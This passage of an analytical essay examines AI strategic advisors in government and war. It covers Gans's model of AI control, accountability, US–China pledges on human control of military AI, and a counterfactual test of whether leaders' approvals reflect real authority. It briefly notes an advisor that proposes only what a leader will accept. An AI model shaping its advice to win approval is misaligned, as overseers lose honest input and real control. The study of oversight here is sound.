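Gans argues that control typically adds most in the middle. With little data, the AI strategist has little to contribute, and with plenty of data, managers already do what it recommends. A strategist can also help by making decisions fit together, even when managers know more about each decision on its own. (Gans's full formula gives control some value even when managers always follow the advice, provided they are less confident than the strategist. This is hard to accept, because the same choice is equally likely to be right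 whoever makes it.)

The model assumes the differences between people and machines rather than measuring them. Gans admits that, in a sense, the contrast "lacks foundation" and draws on stereotypes. The assumption about agreement looks especially doubtful now that AI systems have out-persuaded elite debaters. Managers may follow an eloquent advisor even when there is little evidence that it is right.

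Gans's *AI as strategist*, a later article for managers, suggests that firms could at first give AI formal control, with human oversight, where data exist but people still disagree. As its record builds trust, the AI would need less of that control. A company choosing between production technologies might learn a lot this way at a tolerable cost. But a government at war would be giving the machine power before anyone knew whether it deserved trust.

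In the bottom row of the table, an AI strategist with no formal power gets its way 95% of the time. Gans treats this as a reason the strategist doesn't need formal power, but it also means a leader can be formally in charge of decisions that the AI in effect makes.

### What a military adviser answers for

When a government considers going to war, its senior commanders advise a small group of political leaders on what the enemy can do and may intend, what military options exist and what each is likely to lead to. Software could draft all of this advice. But when a commander tells the cabinet that a landing will take ten days, ministers can ask what the estimate assumes about the weather, which officers disagreed and what losses the commander considered acceptable. The government can dismiss a commander who concealed serious doubts, and a parliament can investigate. A government can correct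 an automated advisor or switch it off, but the advisor holds no office and owes nobody an account of its conduct.

It is less clear that responsibility improves advice. People with something to lose have a reason to check their work, but also a reason to be overcautious or hide mistakes. Responsibility does make some objections more informative. A general who threatens to resign over a planned attack is risking a career, so ministers have reason to take the objection seriously. An automated advisor has no career to risk, and its refusal may just be a quirk of its training. Where an advisor has a published record of accuracy, as in forecasting, ministers can learn more from that record than from anyone's willingness to resign.

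A person can also be responsible in name only. A commander who can say only that the software estimated ten days isn't really answering for the estimate. They may still be able to answer for relying on it if they know who tested the software, on what kinds of landing, and how often it was wrong. If they don't know that either, the government can blame them for a mistake that nobody was able to prevent. Making the developer pay for faulty estimates would encourage it to be careful, but voters would still need somebody to answer for accepting the risk of war.

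In June 2026, US Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills on the military use of AI. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that the bills aim to preserve human accountability and judgment and to protect people's skills as the armed forces adopt AI. Congress had not passed either bill by late November.

### Decisions reserved for people

A rule can keep people in a role regardless of their skill. Professional Go players still win titles because official games exclude the programs that could beat them. Governments can likewise reserve decisions for people, most obviously the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping endorsed the principle that humans should keep control over that decision, according to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*.

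Two years later, Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding. The day after they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks included the agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

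Bessent's wording covers far more decisions than the 2024 principle but requires less of people in each one. An officer who presses a button to approve a strike is involved in the decision but may not control it. The wording also leaves unclear which actions count as major. If the two governments keep the 2024 principle as well, it remains the stricter rule for nuclear weapons.

Before the summit, researchers had proposed more precise rules through a dialogue between the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents an American and a Chinese view. According to BOL News, Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on another country's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University called for a shared definition of "meaningful human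 control", because otherwise both countries could claim to have it while giving their machines very different degrees of autonomy. Neither government has formally adopted the proposals.

A definition that covers only the final approval would miss much of the problem. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. A stricter rule would name the official who decides and guarantee that person a minimum time to decide, the information behind the recommendation, and at least one alternative. A missile crisis may not allow that much time, so governments would have to decide beforehand what happens when the minimum can't be met.

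Prospects for binding agreements are poor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. On the day they met, Trump and Xi joined Russian President Vladimir Putin in declaring that nuclear war must never be fought. The three announced no arms-control talks, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). However, Perry World House thinks there might be more room for cooperation on AI in nuclear forces than in other areas of AI or nuclear policy.

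Reserving a decision for humans is a disadvantage if the machine would decide better. Many governments would gladly accept that disadvantage for nuclear weapons, because a mistaken launch can't be undone and no advisor has a record in nuclear war, but few would accept it for fuel deliveries.

### Two governments with the same advisor

Rules and responsibility keep people in their positions but don't make one government more successful than another. Csaszar and colleagues suggest that if rivals can all buy accurate forecasts, advantage will shift to private data, distinctive ways of framing problems, and the ability to act on forecasts and learn from the results. Their Kickstarter tournament didn't test this, but each could plausibly give one government an advantage over another with the same advisor.

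Private data is the simplest case. If one government has a source inside the neighbour's army, its copy of the advisor has better evidence. Software can take over much of the collecting and sorting, but it will have more trouble replacing an officer who is the only person the source trusts. Even then, the officer contributes the relationship, and the advisor may be better at interpreting the source's reports.

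Governments can also ask the advisor different questions. One might ask how to stop a neighbour from attacking, while another asks why the neighbour wants to attack. Van den Steen offers a reason other than bias for leaders to frame problems differently. It makes sense to build a strategy around the decisions one is most confident about, so two leaders who agree on every individual decision can still produce very different strategies. A former admiral might start with the fleet and fit the diplomacy around it, while a former ambassador might do the reverse.

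An advisor can suggest many such framings, but if both governments adopt the one it ranks highest, neither gains an edge. A person who frames the problem differently can break that tie, but could just as easily put their own government at a disadvantage.

How reliably an organization acts on advice can matter more than how good the advice is. If advice helps only when it is right and carried out in time, a government with an 85% accurate advisor that carries out 70% of the advice in time succeeds about 60% of the time. A rival with an 80% accurate advisor that carries out 90% in time succeeds 72% of the time. Software can speed up routine orders and track deliveries, but a reluctant ministry will cooperate only if it trusts the software or somebody with authority insists.

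A slower government can reverse such a lead by learning. If it eliminates a fifth of its remaining delays each year, the share of advice it carries out in time rises from 70% to about 90% in five years. An automated advisor could compare every order with its result and find the causes of delay faster than human inspectors. But it needs people to let it record the failures, and officials whose careers depend on hiding them may not want to allow that.

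AI could therefore take over much of the work behind all these advantages. A government might keep its edge over rivals while its people contributed less and less to that edge. The hardest task to automate would be getting people to share information, admit mistakes and cooperate when they disagree. Their willingness to do so depends partly on whether they believe their leader can still make decisions.

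### A test of real authority

A leader's authority is real in a particular case if the decision would have been different had the leader's own information or aims been different while the advice stayed the same. Write the decision as *D*(*r*, *i*, *v*), where *r* is the recommendation, *i* the leader's information and *v* the leader's aims. The leader passes the test if there is some realistic and relevant change, to *i′* or *v′*, for which

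$$D(r, i', v) \neq D(r, i, v) \quad \text{or} \quad D(r, i, v') \neq D(r, i, v).$$

*D* has to be the decision the organization carries out. If the leader changes their mind but the troops follow the original recommendation, *D* hasn't changed. The change used in the test also has to be realistic. Almost any leader would reject advice after learning that an enemy had written it, so passing the test that way would mean very little.

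In the border example, both leaders accepted a 30% chance of attack. Suppose the advisor recommends reinforcing, and the leader who expects little from the peace talks agrees. That leader has real authority, despite approving the recommendation, if they would have refused it had they valued the talks, but the advisor made the decision if they would have approved it anyway.

Now take a leader who approves 200 recommendations in a row. This record doesn't prove that the advice was good, because a leader who signs everything would approve 200 bad recommendations too. It doesn't prove empty approval either. Imagine a careful leader who catches 60% of bad recommendations and never rejects a good one. If the advisor is right with probability *a*, the chance that this leader approves all 200 is

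$$\bigl(1 - 0.6(1-a)\bigr)^{200}.$$

| Advisor is right | Chance that the careful leader approves all 200 |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 4 in a million |
| 95% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 30% |
| 99.9% | 89% |

An inspector who knew that the advisor was right only 90% of the time would have good reason to suspect that this leader had stopped checking. If the advisor were right 99% of the time, the leader's 200 approvals would be much weaker evidence of that. An inspector who had first thought the leader equally likely to be careful or to sign everything would then put the chance that the leader signs everything at about 77%. But the inspector has to learn the advisor's accuracy from something other than the approval record.

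Gans's model has the same ambiguity. He uses *ρ* for both the chance that a manager independently agrees with the strategist and the chance that the manager follows the recommendation. A manager who reached the same conclusion alone and one who simply obeyed would look identical in the log, but they could respond very differently to new information.

Strong authority can even produce a long run of approvals. An advisor, like Van den Steen's outsider, may propose only what the leader is likely to accept, or the staff may remove objectionable plans before the leader sees them. A leader can also decide in advance to accept all routine advice about fuel. The leader has authority over that policy if a worse record of fuel estimates would have led the leader to change it.

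An exercise can approximate what a leader would have done in different circumstances, which nobody can observe. Organizers show the leader 40 past recommendations again, keeping the recommendations the same but changing the circumstances. In 20 cases they change a fact or an aim that matters, such as the health of the neighbour's president, and in the other 20 they change something irrelevant. A leader who changes 12 decisions in the relevant cases and one in the others is using their own information and aims. One who changes a single decision in each set is probably just following the advice, and one who changes eight in each may be deciding almost at random. Planting a bad recommendation is a different exercise, which tests whether the leader can spot an error.

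Leaders may take more care when they know somebody is testing them, so investigators should look at real decisions too. A change of government offers a rough check. If a new minister with very different aims approves the same kinds of recommendations as the last one, the minister's aims may not be affecting the decisions. Investigators would need to find out whether anybody had given the advisor the new aims. If the advisor had them and its recommendations still hadn't changed, either the aims made no difference to these decisions or the advisor failed to take them into account, and investigators should find out which.
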